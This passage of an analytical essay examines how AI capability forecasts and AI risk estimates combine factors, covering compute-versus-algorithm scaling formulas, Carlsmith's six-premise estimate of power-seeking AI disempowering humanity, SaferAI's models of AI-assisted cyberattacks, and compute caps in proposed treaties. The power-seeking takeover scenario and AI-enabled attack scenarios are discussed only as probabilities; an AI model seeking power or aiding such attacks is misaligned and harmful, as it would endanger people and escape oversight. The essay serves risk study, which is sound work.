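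The second column shows that adding interactions can make forecasts worse. With two known models, the compute-only formula could have a separate slope for Yi-1.5, and its error nearly tripled. This is partly because only the largest model was left to predict, but Sloth's error on that model was no higher than before. A slope fitted to two small models is very uncertain, so borrowing a slope from other families can give a better forecast, even if that slope isn't exactly right.

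A formula that predicts existing kinds of model well can still produce strange designs for new ones. Maia Polo and colleagues used theirs to calculate the best use of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. For reasoning, the result was 31 billion parameters and 180 billion tokens, or about 6 tokens per parameter. For knowledge, it was 370 million parameters and 15 trillion tokens, or about 40,000 per parameter. They had restricted the results to the range of their data, and the two token counts are at opposite ends of that range. The accurate forecasts for Yi-1.5 don't support these designs, because all the Yi-1.5 models were trained on the same amount of text.

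The formula was more convincing as a predictor of how much repeated attempts help on mathematics problems. It used a separate estimate of the success probability for each problem, to allow for differences in difficulty. The predictions were close to the real results, though the test covered only three models.

### One trend, split three ways

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tries to separate compute from algorithms over a longer history. It first puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale:

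score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the parameter *a* sets how sharply the score rises around that point. The fit uses 1,324 scores but no information about dates or compute. In cross-validation, which hides some of the scores and predicts them from the rest, the typical error was about 10 percentage points. This tests how well the scale fills gaps among existing models, so it's only weak evidence of how well it forecasts future ones.

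A second formula connects capability to training compute, F:

capability = k × ln F + b

Here b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. Since k is the same for every model, a given rise in b has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor, at any scale. To keep algorithmic progress out of k, the researchers estimated k separately within three families of Meta's LLaMA models and took the average, 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, every year.

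Frontier capability as a whole rose by 0.55 points a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Together, these figures imply that frontier compute grew about 4.5-fold a year. Using that growth rate, we can see how the choice of family changes the explanation:

| Family used for the slope | k | Points a year from compute | Points a year from algorithms and data | Total | Yearly compute-equivalent gain |
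| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 5 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 4 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 20 |

The totals are almost identical, so three forecasters using these slopes would make nearly the same forecast for next year's frontier if compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year. If compute stopped growing, their forecasts would range from 0.26 to 0.40 points a year. With statistical error included, the paper's estimates of the compute-equivalent gain range from 1 to 50.

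The yearly gain is still uncertain if we ignore model families. A slope fitted to all the models is 0.22, which gives a yearly gain of about 3. This slope is probably too high, because models with more compute also tend to have better algorithms. A regression on both compute and release date gives a gain of about 20, but the two variables rise together, so their effects are hard to separate.

All these estimates assume that new algorithms change b but not k. The paper acknowledges that k might change too, in which case algorithms could improve faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but says it lacks the data to test this. If newer methods have steeper slopes, as Gundlach and colleagues found for Transformers compared with LSTMs, then some of the rise in b is the illusion from the worked example.

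The LLaMA slopes do not steepen steadily, since the newest family has the lowest k. But this is weak evidence, because each slope comes from only four models and the researchers are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure. Maia Polo and colleagues note that the LLaMA 3 models they studied were all trained on the same amount of text. If the later models were too, k measures the benefit of a bigger model with data held constant, whereas frontier developers have usually increased both model size and data.

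### How an extrapolation from 2024 turned out

The same paper found that a forecast made in early September 2024 by extending the capability trend would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress. Every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, and the earlier trend contained no sign of them.

Splitting the trend into factors wouldn't have helped. If the growth rates for compute and algorithms came from the same history, they would have added up to the same total and missed the same change. To do better, the forecaster would have needed to know that a new training method was about to arrive and how much it would improve models of that size.

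The researchers chose September 2024 because it was the hardest possible date, so a small error there is encouraging. But it's only one test, and they ran it after the results were known. When they fitted a single change of pace to the whole history, the estimated rate of progress rose from 0.35 points a year before April 2024 to 0.69 afterwards. On simulated data with no acceleration, their detection method reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, so the apparent acceleration may be partly noise.

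Flaws in the benchmarks, such as wrong answer keys, also affect the capability scale. Many of the results came from outside sources that used different prompts, agent software or amounts of inference compute. Better elicitation can therefore raise the measured trend, and a forecaster who adds a separate elicitation gain may count the same improvement twice.

### When one factor changes alone

In the worked example, progress at constant compute is zero, which the evidence suggests is too pessimistic for AI as a whole. Rosetta Stone compared models that used similar amounts of compute at different dates and found that capability rose in every group, by 0.1 to 1.6 points a year, with a median of about 0.4. It describes these estimates as less reliable than its main ones because most groups had fewer than ten models.

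Epoch AI makes a simpler comparison between GPT-3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The two used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b did much better on MMLU, which implies an efficiency gain of 2- to 5-fold a year. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities improved over a recent year in which training compute grew little, and thinks better data explains this more easily than algorithms that depend on scale.

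However, a small model trained today doesn't show what would happen if all developers stopped scaling. Its developer can use methods that other researchers discovered in much larger runs. The model may also learn from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with only 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, without which DistilBERT couldn't have been distilled.

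This matters for plans that would change one factor on purpose. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would limit training runs to 10^24 FLOP. The proposal's case for restricting algorithmic research is that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run at the limit in five years would match a run today with 243 times as much compute. But if part of the threefold gain came from scaling up a few good algorithms, the limit would hold for longer than assumed, and the case for restricting research would be weaker.

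A second plan, AI 2040, would do the opposite, increasing the largest runs from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought expects the slowdown to be difficult, because the benefits of some algorithms become more obvious as compute grows. If nobody had discovered the Transformer, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by a margin researchers could hardly miss. A forecaster who knows only the combined rate of past progress can't predict what would happen under either plan.

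A forecaster who expects compute, data and algorithms to keep growing together should therefore extend their combined trend. Errors in the formula's estimate of each factor's contribution will mostly cancel, and extra interaction terms may only add noise. If one factor is going to stop growing or speed up alone, those errors no longer cancel, so the forecast needs a much wider range and slopes estimated from experiments that vary the factors independently.

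Some of these experiments need little compute. In the worked example, the analyst could train the year-6 algorithm with only the year-0 compute, 10^22 FLOP. The analyst's formula predicts a score of 11.5, because it assumes six years of progress at every scale, but the model would actually score 10. This run would refute the formula with a thousandth of the frontier run's compute. Training the old algorithm with 10^25 FLOP would take a thousand times more compute and reveal nothing, since the analyst already predicts its score of 13 correctly.

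With real algorithms, the analyst wouldn't know the old slope so exactly and would need to test both algorithms at several levels of compute, tuning them separately each time. Historical frontier data mainly covers old algorithms with little compute and new algorithms with a lot. Telling the formulas apart requires the missing combinations, which are old algorithms with a lot of compute and new ones with little. Similarly, the Chinchilla sum fitted the middle of the training grids well but failed towards the corners.

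## When can the factors of a risk estimate be multiplied?

An analyst who estimates the risk of something that has never happened has no past trend to extend. The usual substitute is to break the event into steps, estimate the chance of each step and multiply. The chain rule of probability justifies this:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The rule holds even when the events are dependent, because the conditional probabilities account for the dependence. P(B given A) is the chance of B if A happens, which can differ greatly from today's estimate of B's chance. Suppose A and B each have a 50% chance, but B happens 80% of the time when A does. The chance of both is then 50% × 80% = 40%, whereas multiplying the two 50% figures gives 25%.

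So if the result is wrong, either the inputs or the choice of steps is wrong. The analyst may have used P(B) where the rule needs P(B given A). Or A and C may be enough to cause the harm without B, so including B makes the answer too low. There may also be routes to the harm that avoid these steps, in which case the product is the probability of only one route.

The chain rule is weaker than the multiplicative models of capability in earlier sections, which assume that a factor has the same proportional effect whatever the levels of the others. The chain rule gives the right answer for one set of circumstances, but a policy that lowers P(A) may also change P(B given A).

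### Carlsmith's six premises

A much-discussed estimate of this kind comes from Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report that he first made public in April 2021. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power (such as scientific research or hacking), make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems. He gave these probabilities for events by 2070:

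| Premise | Chance, given the earlier premises | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
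| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, which drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit all the premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He asked readers to treat the numbers as very tentative, and when he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the result ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. Products of many uncertain factors tend to have ranges this wide. Raising the probability of each of the first five premises by a fifth, for example from 65% to 78%, would multiply the result by 2.5.

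He did try to condition each estimate on the earlier ones. For example, he thought the fourth premise became much more likely if the second and third were true, because developers would then probably be building systems that were tempting to deploy but would seek power if deployed.

### The multiple-stage objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, uses "multiple stage fallacy" to mean splitting an event into many stages and multiplying their probabilities to get a number that is far too low. Carlsmith lists several versions of this worry in his own report. People may underestimate how much they would change their minds if several premises came true. They may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the estimate. And the conclusion may be true even if some of the premises are false.

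Reluctance to use high probabilities can make the product of several factors much too low. If six premises should each get 95%, the chance that all are true is 74%. An analyst who never goes above 80% would put it at 26%.

But this lowers the probability of whatever the analyst has written as a list of requirements, so it doesn't always make the estimated risk too low. Someone who listed six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, and gave each 80%, would put the chance of disaster at 74%. People can be just as reluctant to use very low numbers, and give 10% to a premise that deserves 1%. Some forecasters break events into stages because they think people overestimate the chance of dramatic outcomes, and this usually lowers the estimate.

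Carlsmith replies that using very few premises can make it hard to see how many conditions an argument depends on. Some outcomes do need many things to happen, and a possible bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better. He also repeated the estimate with only three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%, and the product was again about 5%. This is a weak check, because he tried to keep all his probabilities consistent and had become used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

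He concedes that his estimates omit some routes and are therefore lower bounds. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or deploy one by accident. In an online discussion of the report, he doubted that such routes made up more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, the total would be about 10%.

It is harder to tell whether he and others conditioned properly. One critic of the method examined the probabilities that reviewers of the report gave for the same six premises. For 13 of the 15 pairs of premises, the correlation across reviewers was positive, meaning that reviewers who gave one premise a higher probability tended to give the other a higher one too. If each correlation were equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, at least 13 would be positive only 0.4% of the time.

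The critic told readers to put almost no trust in that figure. The 15 correlations come from the same few reviewers, so they aren't independent. Even if the result would be unlikely by chance, the critic's explanation isn't necessarily as likely to be true. The critic also wondered whether they would have reported a result that went the other way. Finally, the critic had left out one reviewer and spread another's combined estimates evenly over several premises, which could itself create some correlation.

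Even taken at face value, the finding concerns disagreement between people, not dependence between events. A reviewer whose numbers are all high may have conditioned each one perfectly. But the correlation matters when we combine the reviewers' estimates. Suppose one reviewer gives 90% to each of six premises and another gives 30%. Their products are 53% and 0.07%, which average 27%. If we instead average their estimates for each premise first, we get 60% for each and a product of only 4.7%.

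### When one cause affects every step

Suppose some harm requires five steps, and an analyst gives each step a 50% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.5^5, or 3.1%.

Now suppose the analyst is unsure how capable the AI system is. It is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of success at every step, or weak, with a 10% chance. Each step still has an average chance of 50%. But the chance that all five succeed is the average of 0.9^5 and 0.1^5, which is 29.5%, more than nine times the 3.1% obtained by multiplying the five averages.

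The chain rule gives the same answer if the analyst conditions correctly:

| Step | Chance, if all earlier steps succeeded | Chance of getting this far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 82% | 41% |
| 3 | 89.0% | 36.5% |
| 4 | 89.9% | 32.8% |
| 5 | 90.0% | 29.5% |

A success at the first step makes it 90% likely that the system is strong, so the chance of success at the second step is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Few people who had estimated the second step at 50% on its own would raise it that far after a single success. This tendency to adjust too little is the strongest part of the multiple-stage objection, but it is a problem with the inputs rather than with multiplying them.

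For two uncertain quantities X and Y, the size of the error is

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

E stands for the average, and the covariance, Cov(X, Y), is positive if X and Y tend to be above or below their averages together. In the example, X and Y are the chances of success at the first two steps. Both are 0.4 above average if the system is strong and 0.4 below if it is weak, so the covariance is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Adding this to 0.5 × 0.5 gives the 41% in the table. The formula also applies to quantities that aren't probabilities, such as the number of attackers and the damage each one does. If the covariance is negative, multiplying the averages overstates the risk.

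Dependence has the opposite effect if the steps are alternatives. Suppose either of two methods would be enough, and each has an average success rate of 50%. If they are independent, at least one works 75% of the time. With the strong or weak system, at least one works only 59% of the time, because a weak system tends to fail at both. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence will therefore overestimate the chance that an attack with a backup method succeeds, while underestimating it for an attack that needs every step.

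### SaferAI's cyber models

In December 2025 SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published a detailed attempt to calculate a risk from its factors. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine scenarios. Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack, and the attackers range from amateurs to the most capable state groups. In every model,

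expected annual damage = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself a product. The team chose the necessary steps for each scenario from a public catalogue of 14 kinds of step, and estimated each one as

P(this step succeeds, given that the previous step succeeded and given the AI's benchmark score)

Murray and colleagues argue that conditioning on the previous step is enough, because the whole attack fails if any step fails. This is correct if success at a step implies success at every earlier step. An expert who considered only the previous step would lose some information. In the five-step example, that expert would give every step after the first 82%, making the product 22.6% instead of 29.5%.

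The team first estimated a baseline for each scenario without useful AI, mainly from past data. They then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve security problems up to a certain difficulty. For this they used two benchmarks of 40 tasks each, Cybench and BountyBench. No data connects scores on these benchmarks to real damage, so the estimates of AI's effect had to come from expert judgement.

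Human experts did this for only one of the nine scenarios. The team approached 43 people, and nine agreed. The model had ten factors and each benchmark had five levels of difficulty, so a full set required 50 estimates, each with a range and a rationale. The experts gave estimates, discussed them in a workshop, then gave a second set. To limit the work, the team didn't ask about factors with a baseline probability of at least 85%. For the other eight scenarios, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

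Both groups estimated the same scenario, an attack on small companies, so their estimates can be compared. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70%.

Multiplication makes such gaps larger. If two factors are each 70% lower, their product is about 11 times lower. The human experts did estimate a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated experts, in some cases more than ten times larger. This doesn't show that the simulated experts were wrong, since neither set of estimates is supported by real outcomes.

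In the models, the best AI systems of October 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, which involved attacks on large companies and espionage by states. Murray and colleagues give two reasons for the reductions. The simulated experts thought that AI tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. They also tended to replace wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, which lowered the averages. Small reductions also compound, so lowering each of four factors by 10% lowers the product by 34%. Part of the apparent fall in risk may therefore come from how the simulated experts expressed their uncertainty.

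Murray and colleagues also calculated how much each factor contributed to the change in risk. They used Shapley values, as Ho and colleagues did for compute and algorithms, but on a logarithmic scale. Because the model is a product, each factor's contribution is the logarithm of its gain. If AI doubled the number of attackers and multiplied the chance of success by eight, the two factors would account for 25% and 75% of the change on this scale. None of the four factors consistently contributed most across the scenarios. This method can't show whether the factors strengthen one another, because the way they combine is built into the formula.

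The team describes all these results as illustrative and advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think the models can still help with relative judgements, such as which protections to put in place first.

### How much a benchmark score helps

Murray and colleagues note that conditioning on benchmark scores accounts for some of the dependence between steps. It would account for all of the dependence in the five-step example if a score showed for certain whether the system was strong or weak. Multiplying the five chances would then give the correct chance of success, which is 59% for a strong system and 0.001% for a weak one.

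Real benchmarks are less informative. Suppose a test passes 80% of strong systems and fails 80% of weak ones. An analyst who knows only the test result, and multiplies the average chance at each step, gets the following:

| Test result | Average chance per step | Product of five steps | True chance that all five succeed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass | 74% | 22% | 47% |
| Fail | 26% | 0.1% | 12% |

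The product is too low by a factor of about two after a pass and about a hundred after a fail. The error is larger after a fail because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the test missed a strong system. A developer would also be most likely to conclude that a system was safe after a fail.

Murray and colleagues account for another source of dependence when they combine the experts' estimates. Their simulation picks one expert at random, draws every factor from that expert's estimates, and repeats this many times. This keeps a pessimist's high numbers together and avoids the error of averaging premise by premise. But the experts give a separate range for each factor, so they can't express that if AI turns out more useful than they expect at one step, it will probably be more useful at the others too.

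The models also treat each step as a complete success or failure, but an attacker might finish a step and leave traces that make later steps harder. Murray and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that future models represent such dependencies directly.

### Averages over different attackers

The four-factor product can go wrong even if nothing is uncertain, because attackers differ. Here is an invented population of 100 attackers:

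| | Amateurs | Professionals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 90 | 10 |
| Attempts per year, each | 10 | 2 |
| Chance of success | 1% | 50% |
| Damage per success | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Total expected damage per year | $90,000 | $10 million |

The true total is about $10.1 million. If we average each row over the 100 attackers, we get 9.2 attempts, a 5.9% chance of success and $109,000 of damage per success. Multiplying these three averages together, and then by 100 attackers, gives only $5.9 million, because the attackers who succeed most often also do the most damage.

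The product is exact if the analyst averages each factor over the right cases. The success rate is averaged over all attempts (19 expected successes in 920 attempts, or 2.1%), and the damage is averaged over successful attempts only (about $531,000). This is the chain rule again, since each average covers only the cases left after the previous factor. Building a separate model for each type of attacker, as SaferAI did, also reduces the problem.

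It also shows why separate estimates of the factors can conflict. If AI attracted many new amateurs, the average success rate per attempt could fall even if every attacker had become more capable. An expert estimating the number of attackers and another estimating the success rate would therefore need to have the same population in mind.

### Independence as the default assumption

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026), based partly on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current risk models assume their parameters are independent. It calls this assumption "rarely justified", since an AI system that is useful for one step of an attack is probably useful for others. Three of the paper's authors also worked on SaferAI's cyber models, so the criticism comes partly from people who build such models.

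The main obstacle to modelling the relationships between parameters is the amount of information required. Five parameters form 10 pairs, and ten form 45. Jackson and colleagues warn that modelling all these relationships can add more uncertainty than it removes, and see this as a practical reason to use fewer parameters.

A cheaper approach is to model a shared cause. In the five-step example, a single variable, whether the system is strong or weak, accounts for the dependence among all ten pairs. But the analyst still has to guess how much the shared cause matters:

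| Chance per step, strong or weak system | Average per step | Chance that all five succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% or 50% | 50% | 3.1% |
| 70% or 30% | 50% | 8.5% |
| 90% or 10% | 50% | 29.5% |
| 100% or 0% | 50% | 50% |

The average in the second column never changes, so knowing the five averages exactly would still leave the answer very uncertain. The analyst also needs evidence about whether successes at different steps tend to occur together, for example from tests in which the same AI system attempts the whole sequence.

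Assuming independence can also make a system look less safe than it is. A safety case is a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough to use, and it usually rests on many smaller claims. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) notes that high confidence in the conclusion requires extremely high confidence in every claim, and that simple ways of combining the claims often assume independence. If 20 independent claims each have a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 82%. The chance is higher if the claims tend to be true or false together, perhaps because they rely on the same tests.

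Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different structures and comparing them. Two models may give different estimates of the total damage but the same answer about which protection would reduce it most, which Jackson and colleagues treat as a good sign. This agreement is much weaker evidence if all the models assume independence, because they could then share the same error.

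Workshop participants also thought that many current models give lower bounds, because they cover only some of the possible scenarios. Carlsmith describes his own estimate the same way. However, leaving out scenarios makes a total too low only if the estimates for the included scenarios are about right. If an analyst overestimates the chance of several steps, the product can exceed the true risk despite the omissions. A true lower bound can show that a risk is large enough to act on, but it can't establish that a system is safe.

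### When attackers respond to defences

Risk analysts had a similar dispute about terrorism long before they applied these methods to AI. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) examined formulas that analysts used to decide which parts of US infrastructure to protect. In these formulas, threat is the chance of an attack, vulnerability is the chance that it succeeds, and consequence is the resulting damage.

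One of Cox's objections is that correlations between the terms can make the formula rank risks in the wrong order. For example, two sites might be equally likely to be attacked on any day. On half the days, the first site is quiet, and an attack has a 10% chance of success and would cause 10 units of damage if it succeeded. On the other days, the site is crowded and hard to guard, and an attack has a 90% chance of success and would cause 90 units. At the second site, an attack always has a 60% chance of success and would cause 50 units. The true average damage per attack is 41 units at the first site and 30 at the second. But multiplying the average chance of success by the average damage gives only 25 for the first site, so the second appears to need protection more.

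The omitted dependence matters for SaferAI's claim that its models can help with relative judgements even though the exact numbers are unreliable. The ranking of scenarios might not change if the dependence were equally strong in all of them, but if some scenarios have many linked steps and others have few, the ranking could be wrong as well as the numbers.

Cox also objects that attackers choose their targets after looking at the defences. Suppose an attack on site A has an 80% chance of success and one on site B has a 70% chance, with damage of 100 units at either. An attacker who can strike only once chooses A, so the estimated threat is 100% for A and zero for B. A defender can afford to reduce the chances of success by a total of 60 percentage points. The formula, with the threat held fixed, compares two plans like this:

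| Plan | A's chance | B's chance | Expected damage, fixed threat | Expected damage, attacker chooses again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spend everything on A | 20% | 70% | 20 | 70 |
| Divide the spending | 45% | 45% | 45 | 45 |

Spending everything on A is the worse plan because the attacker moves to B, yet the formula favours it. The numbers for threat, vulnerability and consequence were all correct before the defender acted. The error came from assuming that the defender could change one without affecting the others.

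Cox instead recommends two-level models, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses a defence accordingly. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes his conclusion that such models appear practical for this purpose. They also rely on assumptions, which in the example are that the attacker knows how well each site is defended and can switch targets freely. If the attacker didn't know about the new defences, or cared only about A, the fixed-threat calculation would be right.

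The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found that treating risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence is a suitable way to break it into parts. This is compatible with much of Cox's criticism, because the function doesn't have to be a product of the three terms and can allow threat to depend on vulnerability.

SaferAI's models do not represent in detail how defenders would respond to AI. Murray and colleagues left this out because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, but they say the models could include it later. They add that a higher success rate might attract more attackers, which would make the first factor in their formula depend on the third. Jackson and colleagues see the same weakness in most AI risk models, which describe one typical attack against a fixed defence. Modelling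 how both sides respond is possible but requires many more parameters. The workshop paper suggests frequent updates as an alternative, although participants doubted that the field has enough resources to keep up.

### Do explicit factors make disagreements clearer?

The best argument for publishing the factors is that other people can find the ones they disagree with. Carlsmith gives this as a main reason for using numbers at all. Two people might both put the risk of a catastrophe at 5%, one because they think powerful AI is very likely but easy to control (90% × 5.6%), the other because they think it is unlikely but hard to control (10% × 50%). They would probably support different policies, but a reader who saw only the 5% would not know that they disagreed.

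The SaferAI exercise provides some evidence that this works. The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about the chances of success at each step. Part of the difference may arise because a probability can't exceed 100%. Breaking the risk into factors also exposed apparent mistakes that nobody could have noticed in a single estimate of total damage. One expert estimated a value with AI that was a third of the baseline they had been shown, and another gave the same answer for a factor at every level of AI capability.

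A numerical prediction is also much easier to check and refute than a prediction that damage will increase "significantly". In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage. If real losses don't rise from one year to the next, reviewers know that something is wrong and can look for the faulty factor.

But a list of factors doesn't show disagreements about dependence. Two experts might both give 50% to each of the five steps in the earlier example, even though one thinks the steps are unrelated and the other thinks a single capability largely determines all of them. The first expert should then expect the whole sequence to succeed about 3% of the time, and the second about 30%. An interviewer could discover this disagreement by also asking each expert to estimate the probability of the whole sequence directly and comparing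 that estimate with the product.

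## Does changing one factor change the hazard in proportion?

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as an AI system's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. If a hazard is the product of several factors, halving any factor halves the hazard, and removing one removes the hazard. A government could then restrict whichever factor is easiest to reduce and predict how much the hazard would fall. But if another factor can substitute for the restricted one, the hazard falls by less. If a different factor already limits the hazard, the restriction might do nothing. We can check whether the hazard changes in proportion to training compute, training data and the human user's contribution.

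### Thresholds on training compute

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce any large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The developer can dispute the presumption, and the European Commission can also apply these duties to models below the threshold. The Act therefore uses compute as a first proxy for capability. One advantage of compute is that developers can estimate it before they have a model to test.

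The 10^24 FLOP limit mentioned earlier is much stricter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on all training runs above that size. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and developers could give existing models at most 10^23 FLOP of further training. The limit uses compute as a proxy for how close a model might come to superintelligence, meaning AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues say nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous capabilities, so they chose a low number, below the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP already used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. They chose compute partly because inspectors can check it, since large training runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

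Neither rule requires the hazard to be proportional to compute. A threshold is useful if the models above it are mostly more dangerous than those below it. Proportionality would also be a poor assumption. Halving compute raises the reducible loss by only 6% on the OpenEuroLLM curve from earlier, but a particular dangerous ability could fall by much more than 6% or hardly at all, depending on how close the model is to the minimum skill the task needs.

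Both rules count the compute used to train a model but not the compute it uses to answer questions, and developers can partly substitute one for the other. If the shift to reasoning models improved performance as much as ten times more pretraining compute would, as the earlier estimate suggests, a reasoning model trained with 10^24 FLOP would match an older kind of model trained with 10^25, though each answer would take much more compute. It would comply with the proposed cap while performing like a model at the EU threshold. Scher and colleagues recognise this problem, and add that if someone had already trained a dangerous model, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would be more intrusive.

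### Five years under a cap

Better algorithms can also substitute for compute. If they improve threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a run at the cap in five years would match one using 243 times (3^5) as much compute today. Forethought reports a slower rate for constant compute, with the compute needed halving every 13 months, which gives a multiple of about 25 (2^(60/13)).

Forethought's slower rate describes training runs of 10^18 FLOP, a million times smaller than the cap, and depends almost entirely on the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, which developers can't make twice. Extending the earlier estimates to 10^18 FLOP, the Transformer was worth roughly 60-fold there, out of a total gain of 155-fold from 2017 to 2025. That leaves only about 2.6-fold for everything else. The last row of the table extends that remainder into the future:

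| Progress at constant compute | Gain after five years | Equivalent run today (FLOP) | Years until a run at the cap matches a 10^25 run today |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threefold a year | 243 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 2.1 |
| Halving every 13 months | 25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3.6 |
| The same estimate without the Transformer | 1.8 | 1.8 × 10^24 | 19 |

The last row is probably too low for AI as a whole. It leaves out better training text and nearly everything developers do after pretraining, and it relies on an extrapolation from very small models. But it shows how little we can infer from the 13-month figure about a future without another invention as important as the Transformer.

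The rate of progress also matters for enforcement. The proposal would let people keep up to 16 H100 AI chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. At half their maximum speed, 16 H100s would need about four years to perform 10^24 operations. After five years in which the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, the same chips could reach that capability in six days. If the compute needed halved every 13 months instead, they would take two months. Scher and colleagues conclude that continued progress would eventually require monitoring ordinary consumer computers, which they consider undesirable and perhaps impossible.

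This is one of their three reasons for restricting AI research as well as compute. Another is that progress sometimes comes in jumps. Their example is the Transformer, which Ho and colleagues estimated gave a 7.2-fold gain, or nearly two years of average progress. The third is that researchers might find an entirely different approach to AI that needs far less compute. A slower average rate weakens only the argument from steady progress. The danger from jumps could be greater than they suggest, because *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* extrapolates a gain of about 350-fold for the switch from LSTMs to Transformers at 2023 levels of compute, which are below the cap. If that is right, a comparable invention could make the cap nearly useless at once. The agreement is meant to prevent this by allowing only approved techniques in runs above 10^22 FLOP.

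### Restricting compute or restricting algorithms

If the best algorithms need a lot of compute, a cap on compute also slows algorithmic progress. The cap then reduces the hazard by more than a forecaster would predict by multiplying separate growth rates, which assumes that algorithmic progress continues unchanged. Forethought therefore thinks a cap could last longer than Scher and colleagues assume, with less need to ban research.

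The AI 2040 plan would suppress algorithms while compute keeps growing, and the same interaction makes this harder. Forethought gives the example of an algorithm that is worth a 3-fold increase in compute today but might be worth a 100-fold increase in larger future runs. Delaying its discovery would make the eventual jump bigger, and the algorithm would become harder to overlook each year. So restricting algorithms alone would reduce the hazard by less than the product of the factors predicts.

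Both conclusions assume that future improvements will resemble the Transformer. If most of them help at every scale, a cap will lose its effect at roughly the rate Scher and colleagues expect. Sanderson and colleagues expect developers to find more improvements of this kind, and argue that hardware restrictions alone can't stop progress. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, agrees that restrictions would slow the largest advances without stopping the smaller ones. He adds that the smaller advances make a threshold hard to choose, since capabilities can improve a lot below it.

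DeepSeek-V3 is evidence that a developer can replace some of its compute with better algorithms, though people often cite it as proof that algorithms can replace hardware altogether. DeepSeek, which had limited access to advanced chips because of US export controls, reported using 2.8 million processor hours to train the model. Meta used 30.8 million hours on better chips for Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about the same or worse. The comparison is rough, and some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. DeepSeek-V3 is also weak evidence that a developer could do this with only a small amount of compute, because Josephson notes that the most valuable methods DeepSeek used work best at large scale. DeepSeek's chief executive said that the company's problem was the ban on chips rather than a shortage of money.

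### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training text

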